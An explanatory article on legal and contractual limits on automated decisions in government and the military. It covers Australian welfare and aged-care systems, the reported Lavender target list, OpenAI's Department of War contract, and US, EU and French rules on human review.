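# Limits on automated AI decisions in government and the military, and the human review of fast decisions

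## What a limit on automated decisions is

A limit on automated decisions is a rule that keeps computer systems from making certain decisions about people on their own. It may appear in a statute, a military directive, a contract or the terms on which a company sells its software. Some limits forbid the automated decision outright, others require a person to approve it first, and others give the person affected a way to have it corrected. Most concern high-stakes decisions, such as refusing a benefit or approving a target for attack, meaning decisions that can seriously affect someone's life, liberty, income or rights, or a state's use of force.

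### A cancelled payment and a name on a target list

Unemployed people in Australia who claim income support must look for work, attend appointments and carry out other tasks. Those who fail without a valid reason collect demerit points, and those with enough points enter a penalty stage. There, the first failure costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks' and the third leads to cancellation. A largely automated system runs the scheme. Until 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment once they had found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse. Parliament then made the penalty discretionary, so an official had to weigh the job seeker's circumstances before cancelling, but nobody updated the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the federal government, investigated and reported in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*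 (2025) that 964 job seekers had their payments automatically and unlawfully cancelled after the change.

The second case comes from the war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) used accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers to describe Lavender, a program that marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. At its peak, the program's list held as many as 37,000 people. An officer still had to authorise each strike, but one of the six reported spending about 20 seconds on a name, only to check that it belonged to a man. In a statement quoted by David Meyer (2024) in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, the Israeli army denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The officers are anonymous, and their testimony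 is the main evidence for how the army used the list.

In both cases, a person's records affect what happens to that person through four stages. Data go into the system. The system produces an output, such as a score, a rank or a recommendation. A decision turns the output into a commitment to act, and the effect follows.

| Stage | The job seeker's payment | The name on the target list (as the officers described it) |
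|---|---|---|
| Data | Records of missed appointments, interviews and job searches | Photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections |
| Output | A third penalty, which the software equated with cancellation | A score from 1 to 100 for resemblance to known militants |
| Decision | The cancellation, which the law left to an official and the software made alone | An officer's authorisation of the strike |
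| Effect | No payment for four weeks, then a new application | An airstrike, usually at night and on the family home |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) draws much the same distinctions between a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution. These distinctions are useful because mistakes can enter at different stages. Lavender's training data reportedly included some civil defence workers, which is a fault in the data. In the Australian scheme, the data and the output could both be right, since the job seeker might have missed every appointment on record, but the cancellation was still unlawful because nobody had considered the circumstances. A limit on automated decisions governs the third stage, the decision itself. It helps with bad data or a bad score only if the person deciding notices them.

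### The terms, and the trouble with "in the loop"

An adverse decision takes something from a person or refuses them something. A cancelled payment is an ordinary example, and an approved strike is the most extreme. An automated decision is one with consequences for someone that a computer system makes without a person deciding, or with a person deciding only in name. A decision-support system recommends, ranks or scores and leaves the formal decision to a person. A blog at Utrecht University classifies Lavender as a decision-support system, which is formally correct.

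In engineering terms, a human is in the loop when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as the officers did with each strike. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Australian scheme would have had a human on the loop if an official had followed the cancellations as they went out and had the power to halt them. In fact, the agencies' quality checks missed the unlawful cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that another 45 cancellations went through automatically under a neighbouring provision even after the responsible department paused cancellations in July 2024.

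The definition of an automated decision includes the words "or only a nominal one", and another Australian case illustrates them. Since November 2025 a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has set the level of government-funded home care that an older person receives. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, and an algorithm assigns a funding class. Lauren Liao, writing for an Australian guide to aged care, explains that the assessor cannot change the class even when they judge it to be clinically wrong. Early official guidance had promised an override, a power to depart from the system's output, but the government removed it before the tool went live. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* traces that choice to the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, based on evidence at a Senate hearing.

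Formally, a person still makes the decision. Internal notes in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) name an "assessment delegate" as the decision-maker, who must use the classification method that the rules prescribe. The responsible minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", a reply that HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) treats as evasive. His reply is accurate about the first stage but does not address the third, where the assessor's work is used as data and nobody who meets the older person can change the result. The classification is therefore an automated decision, even though a person signs it. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool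 among the causes that too often speed older people's decline. In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

The aged-care assessors were "in the loop" by one common definition, which requires only human input "at some level". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, consider that definition so vague that it means practically nothing. They attribute the confusion to the phrase mixing two kinds of loop. In a control loop, a person's instruction changes what the machine does next. In an information loop, a person only knows what is going on, as when a colleague is kept "in the loop" about a meeting. The assessors supply information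 but have no control, so the tool would satisfy a rule that requires a human in the loop but doesn't specify what that person must be able to do.

### Why people want limits, and why agencies automate anyway

The most familiar worry is scale. An official who misreads a rule makes the mistake in their own cases, whereas a program repeats it in every case it handles until someone finds it. The fault in the job-seeker scheme was a single missing step, and it lasted about two years. Abraham's sources put Lavender's error rate at roughly 10 percent. If that rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names did not belong on it. An earlier Australian scheme, Robodebt, automated the recovery of supposed welfare debts. The Royal Commission that investigated it concluded, in a passage the Ombudsman quotes, that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

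A second complaint is that nobody is accountable for the result. One department had drafted the 2022 amendment and another agency ran the payments, and neither made sure that the computer system followed the new law. Parliament had anticipated some of this and required the head of the drafting department to set up a Digital Protections Framework, but the department never did. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports the Ombudsman's view that the department appeared to have passed the risk of these decisions to the job seekers. In the military, a person who approves a decision without assessing it is formally responsible for a judgement that nobody made. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays interviews by the Guardian, quotes an officer who claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp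 of approval".

Automated decisions can also remove a person's chance to be heard. Parliament created the discretion in 2022 so that a job seeker's circumstances would count, and software that skipped this step denied job seekers that hearing. A person on a target list gets no hearing under any system. According to the officers, before October 2023 the substitute was a discussion of the individual target among several members of the military, with sign-off by a legal adviser.

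Better software weakens some of these reasons more than others. It makes fewer errors, but it does not by itself give anyone a hearing or make anyone answerable. In *Digital Humanism*, a legal study of where the European rules came from, Celeste and De Gregorio accept that automated systems can in principle be more accurate, faster and fairer than people, but they still defend the limit on grounds of human dignity, the rule of law and due process. If software reliably outperforms officials, drafters should be willing to lift a limit meant purely to prevent errors, but they have no such reason to lift one meant to secure a hearing. Many rules leave unclear which of the two purposes they serve, which makes it hard to judge later whether they have worked.

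Public bodies have good reasons to automate decisions. They face more cases than their staff can handle, and Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Staff also cost money, and they differ from one another, so two people in the same position can get different answers from different offices. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, though critical of the Australian programmes, fairly describes their promise as something more consistent, efficient and fair than fallible human judgement. That promise has substance, but a consistent system also repeats a drafting mistake in every case it affects, which is how one mistake led to 964 unlawful cancellations.

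Armed forces have the same reasons to automate decisions and a more urgent one, since an opponent determines how fast they must act. An incoming missile leaves people no time to confer. With target lists, the hurry usually comes from the attacker's own side. Abraham cites a 2021 book by an Israeli intelligence commander who called people a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets, and wanted a machine to remove that bottleneck. The Guardian's sources recalled constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets. One of them, who like everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, trusted the machine more than a grieving soldier because it "did it coldly".

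An agency or an army automates decisions because it has too few people or too little time to decide every case. This causes much of the difficulty with limits that require a person to check every case, because the checks need the same staff and time that were already short.

### From the French data law to company rules

The idea of limiting automated decisions goes back at least to 1976, when a French government bill proposed barring judicial and administrative decisions that assessed human behaviour solely on the basis of automated processing. Parliament made the rule stricter for courts. Article 2 of the final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing such a decision on an automated profile of the person at all, while administrations and private bodies could not use the profile as their only basis. Article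 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The parliamentary committee behind the stricter rule wanted judgments to stay "certainly fallible, but essentially human", as Celeste and De Gregorio translate it. The law took effect in 1978, and for years no one imitated it. The OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980 and the Council of Europe's data convention of 1981 contained no such rule.

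The European Union adopted France's limit on automated decisions in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. In 1990 the European Commission had argued that people lose the capacity to influence powerful institutions when those institutions make decisions based solely on a person's "data shadow". Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, keeps the rule, with exceptions. One exception allowed national legislators to authorise automated decisions that French law had previously forbidden, as Lanna (2026) points out in *France*. But France also goes further than the EU rule by regulating decision support. The country's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), describes duties dating from a 2016 law that apply whenever an agency uses an algorithm "to make or help make" a decision about an individual.

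Military rules developed separately. The US Department of Defense has had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries had signed by April 2024, though not Israel, Russia or China. The declaration is not binding, as Meyer notes. AI companies added their own restrictions later, in 2025 and 2026, in the policies that bind their customers and, in OpenAI's case, in a contract with the US Department of Defense. Legislators are still proposing new limits. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, which would set safeguards for automated government decisions and, with exceptions, prevent software from making discretionary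 judgements. It has not become law, and OPAX's page on the bill tracks its progress.

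## How the limit differs from limits on surveillance and on weapons

Rules on automated decisions often appear alongside rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI models for classified work at the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The contract covers all three subjects. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI listed three "red lines" (uses it would not allow): mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

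The announcement gave only one example for automated decisions, systems such as "social credit". The phrase usually means a scheme in which a government scores people on their conduct and rewards or penalises them based on the score. A defence department is unlikely to run such a scheme, but it does make other decisions that can seriously affect a person, including whom to detain and whom to attack. The announcement does not specify whether the red line covers those decisions.

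### The announced limit and the contract clause

OpenAI also published parts of the contract, and on 2 March it added further terms on surveillance. The contract lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes", with exceptions that are each narrower than the red line they are meant to enforce.

| Subject | Red line as announced | Published contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, "consistent with applicable laws" |
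| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of other high-stakes decisions where law, regulation or department policy requires a person's approval |

The contract forbids an automated decision only if an existing rule already reserves that decision for a person. If such a rule exists, the department would break it by automating the decision, even without the contract. The contract gives OpenAI the right to object as a party and, if necessary, to terminate. If no such rule exists, the clause permits the automated decision, however serious the consequences for the person affected.

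The two Australian systems show how much depends on this condition. The law left the decision to cancel a job seeker's payment to an official, so a clause worded like OpenAI's would have forbidden the automatic cancellations. In aged care, the same clause would permit the system, because the rules prescribe the algorithm and the only human approval they require is a delegate's signature on the result. A limit of this kind applies when an agency automates in breach of its own rules, but not when the government has deliberately written rules that let the software decide.

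The clause is narrow in other ways. It bars the department from using the system "to assume" a decision, and on an ordinary reading, a program that only recommends a detention does not assume the decision to detain. The published terms also do not define approval or specify how much time or information the approver must have, or whether the approver must be free to refuse.

For weapons, the clause has a known rule to refer to, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version of this directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", although the Arms Control Association points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. For other high-stakes decisions, the clause names no directive and gives no list, so anyone applying it has to search the statutes and the department's policies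 for each type of decision.

The department also writes its own policies and can change them. OpenAI anticipated this objection and answered that the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that relaxing those rules later would not loosen the contract. That answer does not cover the policies that reserve other decisions for a person, and it is unclear whether the department could withdraw one of those policies and then automate the decision.

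OpenAI's defence of the agreement relies less on this wording than on the arrangements around it. The company supplies the models only through the cloud, runs the safety software itself, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and keeps its security-cleared staff involved. It argues that these layers, together with the contract and existing law, protect better than the usage policies other companies have relied on. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which the contract does not provide for.

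That argument does not apply to decisions. Software in a data centre can issue a detention order, with no need for a computer on board a drone. A classifier might recognise a request to rank suspects, but the request may not show whether a person will think about the ranking afterwards. The questions and answers that OpenAI published with the agreement explain why the company is confident about surveillance and weapons, but give no such explanation for automated decisions.

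Tying the clause to existing rules still has some merit, because it spares both parties an argument about which decisions are high-stakes and leaves that choice to legislators and officials rather than a supplier. OpenAI itself wrote that a good outcome requires "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process". How much protection the clause gives depends on how many decisions legislators and officials have so far reserved for people.

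### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's objection

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked the same department for two of the three limits. It would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department refused these conditions and designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that the government considers a security threat. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the government to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company.

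The dispute was about who may set such limits. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, quotes the administration's complaint that Anthropic was trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon wanted to use AI for "any lawful purpose". Despite the invective, the argument is serious. Commanders answer to an elected government, but a software company does not, and it could stop a lawful operation by how it interprets its own terms. If an army accepted such conditions from every supplier, it would have to plan around all of them.

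The case for Anthropic starts from what the law permits. Laperruque reasons that if the government wants every lawful use and rejects a ban on mass domestic surveillance, it must believe that such surveillance is sometimes lawful. A good deal of history supports that inference. Federal agencies collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one surveillance statute. Military and intelligence agencies now buy large datasets from commercial brokers. The executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking these purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and no independent court has ruled on the question. Where the executive interprets the law in secret, a promise to act lawfully adds little protection. According to OpenAI, Anthropic doubted that the contracts it had seen would secure its two limits.

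Laperruque finds it puzzling that the department accepted from OpenAI what it had just refused from Anthropic. The published wording suggests a partial explanation, although it does not include the department's own reasons for accepting OpenAI's terms. Under OpenAI's clause on weapons and decisions, the department is to follow rules that it or the legislature has made, so officials could sign it without giving a supplier any authority over operations. Anthropic's conditions, at least as both companies describe them, did not depend on what the law required.

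The Pentagon's objection is strongest against limits set by contract and weakest against limits set by statute, because a legislature can forbid automated detention without giving a company control over the military. Laperruque wants OpenAI's terms to be clearer, and also thinks that public debate should settle such matters, rather than "opaque contract provisions". For now, neither of the conditions for which Anthropic was prepared to lose its contract would prevent an automated detention, because a detention order is neither surveillance nor a weapon.

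### What each limit governs

A surveillance limit governs the gathering and analysis of information about people, and protects them from being watched whether or not anything happens to them afterwards. A weapons limit governs the selection and attack of targets by a machine. A decision limit governs the step at which a system's output becomes binding on someone. Of the four stages (data, output, decision and effect), a surveillance limit covers the data and the output, a decision limit covers the decision, and a weapons limit covers the decision and the effect, since an autonomous weapon carries out both.

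An agency can comply with one of these limits and break another. The Australian job-seeker scheme used records that the government properly held and involved no weapons, so only a decision limit could have stopped the cancellations. An intelligence service might store the movements of a million people for years and never act on the records. A decision limit would not apply to that service, even if its files were highly objectionable.

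The limit on automated decisions overlaps more with limits on weapons than with limits on surveillance. OpenAI's clause covers autonomous weapons first and then "other high-stakes decisions", so it treats an attack as one high-stakes decision among several. That is correct, and a single limit could in principle cover both. Weapons have separate rules for practical reasons. A weapon may lose contact with its operator, its effects are usually irreversible, and engineers have to test the machine itself under battlefield conditions. A rule written for benefit payments would omit these issues because it doesn't need to address them.

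The distinction also affects how an inspector checks whether an organisation has kept a limit. For surveillance, the inspector looks at what data the organisation holds and which searches its staff have run. For weapons, the inspector examines what the device can do once activated. For decisions, the inspector examines what a person did between the output and its effect: what they saw, how long they took, and whether they ever departed from the recommendation. This evidence can reveal a serious failure even when the data and software are in order.

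The border between surveillance and decisions is less clear than these definitions suggest, because the US government defines surveillance narrowly. According to Laperruque, it has maintained for over a decade that the word covers only collecting information, not searching it later. OpenAI's terms of 2 March also prohibit deliberate "tracking" and "monitoring", but the laws that the contract cites do not generally define either word. Laperruque asks whether analysing location data to see where someone has been would count as tracking, while computing a social score from the same data would not. If so, the surveillance limit would not cover the score. The decision limit would not cover it either until somebody acted on it, although "social credit" is OpenAI's own example of what that limit should prevent.

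### From bought location data to a strike

An invented case can show where each limit begins and ends. A military unit abroad buys phone location records from a commercial broker. Software gives each phone's owner a threat score based on where the phone has been and which other phones were nearby. One owner scores very high, and the system issues an order to detain him. Troops fail to find him, and days later a strike hits his car.

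US Special Operations Command has already made such a purchase, buying bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if one user in a hundred were American, the military would have obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans. Of the three limits, only the one on surveillance applies here, and its effect depends heavily on its wording. OpenAI's added terms, unlike the original ones, mention commercially acquired data. But they prohibit only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance of US persons, and a buyer of a worldwide dataset can say it was not looking for Americans. The terms do not protect the foreigners in the dataset.

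The threat score is an output of analysis, so a surveillance limit covers it if "surveillance" includes analysis. Under the government's narrower reading, it does not. A decision limit does not normally apply at this stage, because nobody is required to act on the score. But if standing orders require troops to detain everyone above a certain score, the score determines who is detained. The decision limit must then apply to the scoring itself, because there is no later decision for it to cover.

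The decision limit applies to the detention order because a person is about to lose his liberty. The surveillance limit no longer applies, since the unit already has the data, and the weapons limit is irrelevant because nobody has used a weapon. Under OpenAI's wording, one would still have to find a law or policy that requires a human to approve this kind of detention.

Two limits may apply to the strike. Choosing to attack the car is a high-stakes decision, so a general limit on such decisions covers it. A limit on autonomous weapons covers it only if the weapon found and attacked the car without further action by a person. If a pilot fired on a car that the software had nominated, the weapon was not autonomous.

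| Step | Surveillance limit | Decision limit | Weapons limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying location data | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Computing a threat score | Applies if surveillance includes analysis | Applies only if the score settles what happens next | Does not apply |
| Ordering a detention | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
| Carrying out a strike | Does not apply | Applies to the choice of target | Applies if the weapon selects and attacks by itself |

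Only the limit on automated decisions covers the detention. A company or legislature that adopts limits only on surveillance and weapons, as Anthropic did in its negotiations, leaves the detention uncovered.

### A machine-made target list with a human signature

If software produces a list of several hundred people to attack and an officer approves each name, the system is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill, for example, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The officer's approval is such an intervention, even if it takes a few seconds. A surveillance limit like OpenAI's does not apply either, because the people on the list are foreigners.

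The remaining limit, on decisions, works only if it does not count nominal approval as human approval. Laperruque calls such approval "human in loop in name only" and gives the Israeli army's reported use of Lavender as an example. Under OpenAI's published clause, any approval counts. Running the models only in the cloud does not prevent this kind of use, since a data centre can produce a list of targets for ordinary aircraft to bomb. A military could therefore comply with all three published terms while its software in effect chose whom to attack.

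The signature arguably still has some value, because it identifies a responsible officer who may refuse and whom a court can later question. Extending the weapons limit to every program that contributes to a target list would be the wrong way to close the gap, since the limit would then cover ordinary databases and maps as well as Lavender. It would be better to close the gap through the decision limit, by stating what the approving officer must know and be able to do before the approval counts.

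### What the US Congress has proposed

Several members of Congress have tried to put such limits into law. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, proposed the *AI Guardrails Act*, which would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI for three purposes: launching or detonating nuclear weapons, domestic mass surveillance, and lethal autonomous weapons "without human involvement". In its summary of the bill, her office introduces these prohibitions with a much broader principle, that militaries must lay out which decisions stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making".

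The bill's prohibitions do not go as far as the principle. The bill sets no general limit on automated decisions, so it would not cover the detention order in the example. The weapons prohibition is also looser than it first appears. According to the summary, it ensures that humans set "the left and right parameters" of lethal force. A commander could plausibly claim to have done that by fixing an area and a time and letting the weapon choose its targets within them. The bill is firmer on surveillance than OpenAI's contract, because it forbids the use outright, while the contract refers to what other laws allow.

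In its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy, the Senate Armed Services Committee took most of its text on autonomous weapons and military AI from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted the bill into the draft. The draft also includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly wanted to keep humans in authority over the lethal use of force.

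The committee's draft bans AI from the decision to launch nuclear weapons but prohibits little else. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. The conditions are that personnel must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and that the department must design and use the systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

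The draft then gives the old phrase about human judgment some content, by listing what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end the operation
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The draft also requires systems to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy. It would write the existing review process for autonomous weapons into statute and create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure the systems work in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which makes this condition harder to rely on.

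For the machine-made target list, the committee's approach is more useful than Slotkin's weapons prohibition, which is satisfied once a human is involved. Under the committee's draft, an investigator could use the records of target selection to find out why a name was on the list, and an operator could check the monitoring data. But most of these requirements apply to the equipment, and an officer may fail to exercise judgment even when the system enables it. The duty to exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment also leaves as much room for interpretation as it did in the directive.

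The committee's draft offers less for the other steps of the example. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than the competing Democratic bills. Its language about responsibility concerns the use of force, so it probably would not cover a detention order, and is even less likely to cover a dismissal or a refused benefit. Congress has mostly treated military AI as a weapons question. According to Lawfare, the defence law for 2026 already increased congressional oversight of autonomous weapons and of the department's legal analysis of them. The House Armed Services Committee's proposals for 2027 included a programme for tracking and analysing AI incidents.

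On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that combines the Senate committee's draft with the bill the House passed in July. In the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the titles on procurement and research contain several provisions on autonomy, including standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones, autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, and a plan for drone-centred reconnaissance formations. None of the section headings in those two titles refers to human judgment or to decisions about individuals. These headings do not show whether the committee's provisions on judgment and responsibility survived elsewhere in the bill, so a drafter who wants to cite the June wording as law would first need to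 find it in the enacted text.

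## Choosing which decisions the limit covers

A limit on automated decisions may or may not apply to a detention order, a refused promotion or a parking fine, depending on how its drafters describe the decisions it covers. Existing rules describe them in three ways. An effect test covers any decision that affects someone seriously enough. A list names the areas or uses covered, such as credit or asylum. A limit can also cover decisions that another rule already reserves for a person, as OpenAI's contract with the Department of War does. Drafters often combine these methods, and several drafters then exempt the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

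### Effect tests

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or status, as cancelling a benefit does. The second criterion protects people who are denied something they had no legal right to. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Police and prosecutors come under a separate EU directive, which covers decisions that have adverse legal effects for a person or significantly affect them.

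The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set a different test for US agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. OMB counts AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, and access to jobs, housing, credit and government services. An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it, assess its impact, provide human oversight and offer appeals where appropriate, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement.

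This test is broader than Article 22 in that it can apply to decision-support systems, since AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But it is much narrower in another respect, because OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The definition probably excludes the Australian job-seeker program, because that program cancelled payments by a fixed rule. Article 22 refers to automated processing of any kind, which includes such software. A drafter can also include it by writing "computer system" instead of "AI".

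In addition to its test, OMB lists 15 categories that it presumes to be high-impact, including parole, asylum, medical treatment, federal hiring and penalties in benefit programs. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary of its reasons.

An effect test has the advantage that nobody has to predict where agencies will use software next. Its weakness is that the agency that wants to use the software usually applies the test first. In August 2026 the director of the federal personnel office advised agencies on applying the test to recruitment. OMB presumes that résumé screening is high-impact. Kupor (2026) writes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that screening is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the application and justifies the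 result from that record, but that it is if officials merely ratify the output. Kupor adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a system. Even so, two agencies could run identical software and reach opposite conclusions about whether the rules apply, and an inspector would have to read the hiring files to learn which was right.

### Lists

The EU's AI Act defines "high-risk" AI systems mainly through a list. Its Annex III names eight areas and specifies particular uses within each: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under essential services, for example, it includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. High-risk systems remain legal, but their makers and users have duties that include human oversight.

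The EU had planned to apply these duties from 2 August 2026. Its 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A listed system can still be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. Suppliers can therefore tell from a product's intended purpose whether the law applies before anyone uses the product to make decisions, which is often impossible under OMB's test.

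A list provides this certainty but leaves gaps. Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not car insurance, although a driver who cannot get insured may lose a job. The European Commission can add uses to the annex, but only after somebody notices they are missing.

OpenAI's policy for its customers shows how a list can change as the technology does. In July 2025, under OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), users could not "make automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement", and a separate prohibition covered "actions like stock trading". From October 2025 the general policy, OpenAI's *Usage policies*, prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The version in force since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), refers to "high-stakes actions" instead. The term covers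 decisions and also steps, such as transactions and submissions, that materially affect someone's rights, safety, use of essential services or other important interests.

Twelve areas follow, introduced by "such as":

- critical infrastructure
- education
- housing
- employment
- financial activities and credit
- insurance
- legal matters
- medical matters
- essential government services
- safety components of products
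- national security, intelligence and law enforcement
- migration

The change matters because an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, can harm someone without making a decision about them in the usual sense, for example by submitting their asylum application with a page missing. Under the old wording, a customer could argue that the agent had made no decision and that the authority would make it later. The new wording removes that argument, but it is so broad that it could also apply to a tenant who asks an agent to pay the rent each month. OpenAI does not define "human review", so it is unclear whether the tenant's original instruction would count as review.

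The 2026 policy describes effects in general terms and introduces its areas with an open-ended "such as". It is therefore now as much an effect test as a list, and the areas mostly serve as examples.

### Decisions that another rule reserves for a person

The contract clause that OpenAI published covers only decisions for which law, regulation or department policy requires a person's approval. Under German administrative law, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves no discretion or room for assessment. Kate Chaney's Australian bill similarly restricts discretionary judgements by software.

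These rules rely on a choice the legislature has already made, so their coverage changes when the legislature changes that choice. When the Australian parliament made the job-seeker penalty discretionary in 2022, a limit based on discretion would have started to cover the cancellation without being amended. It might have covered part of the decision even earlier, since judging whether someone has a reasonable excuse arguably calls for an assessment. A government can also take a decision out of the limit by prescribing an algorithm, as Australia did for aged care.

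Older laws are also awkward because they rarely require a human being to decide. Their drafters didn't expect anything else to, so they only named an office, in phrases such as "the secretary determines" or "the commander approves." The second phrase could mean that the commander must consider the case, or only that the order must go out in the commander's name. A contract that depends on such phrases needs a rule for interpreting them, and OpenAI's published terms do not include one.

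### The military and national security exclusions

The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. If a police force uses the same system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use. The GDPR also excludes national security. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from its rules on high-impact AI.

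The AI Act's preamble defends the exclusion by arguing that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force. The second argument is reasonable for an airstrike, but international law is little help to a sergeant denied promotion because of a program's output.

The American exclusion covers only national security systems, which statute defines as those used for intelligence, command and control, weapons or similar functions, or those critical to a military or intelligence mission. Routine personnel and payroll systems do not count merely because a mission depends on them. M-25-21 should therefore cover much of the Pentagon's ordinary personnel software, but not a system that proposes people to detain.

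For a time, the US government had separate rules for the systems that OMB left out. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (October 2024) prohibited some uses and attached safeguards to others. For example, an agency could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status. Under the framework, AI was presumed to be high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced whether someone was classified as a suspected terrorist or insider threat, and the classification could affect that person's liberty, employment or safety.

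That framework is no longer in force, so its 2024 lists can be cited as a model for drafting but not as law. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25, the memorandum behind the framework, "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework's own text says it fulfills a requirement of NSM-25, so the rescission almost certainly covers it. Trump ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, a deadline that fell on 3 September, and asked for it to be consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". He also ordered a classified annex, so a public policy may not contain all the rules.

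OpenAI, by contrast, lists national security as a sensitive area and requires customers to get its approval for such uses. Its principles for national security partnerships, published in July 2026, set a limit based on a decision's effect. OpenAI does not support AI systems that, by themselves, make or trigger decisions that directly affect an identifiable person's rights, freedom, safety or legal status, or that deny the person essential services. Its examples include an automated finding that someone meets the legal standard for arrest or detention.

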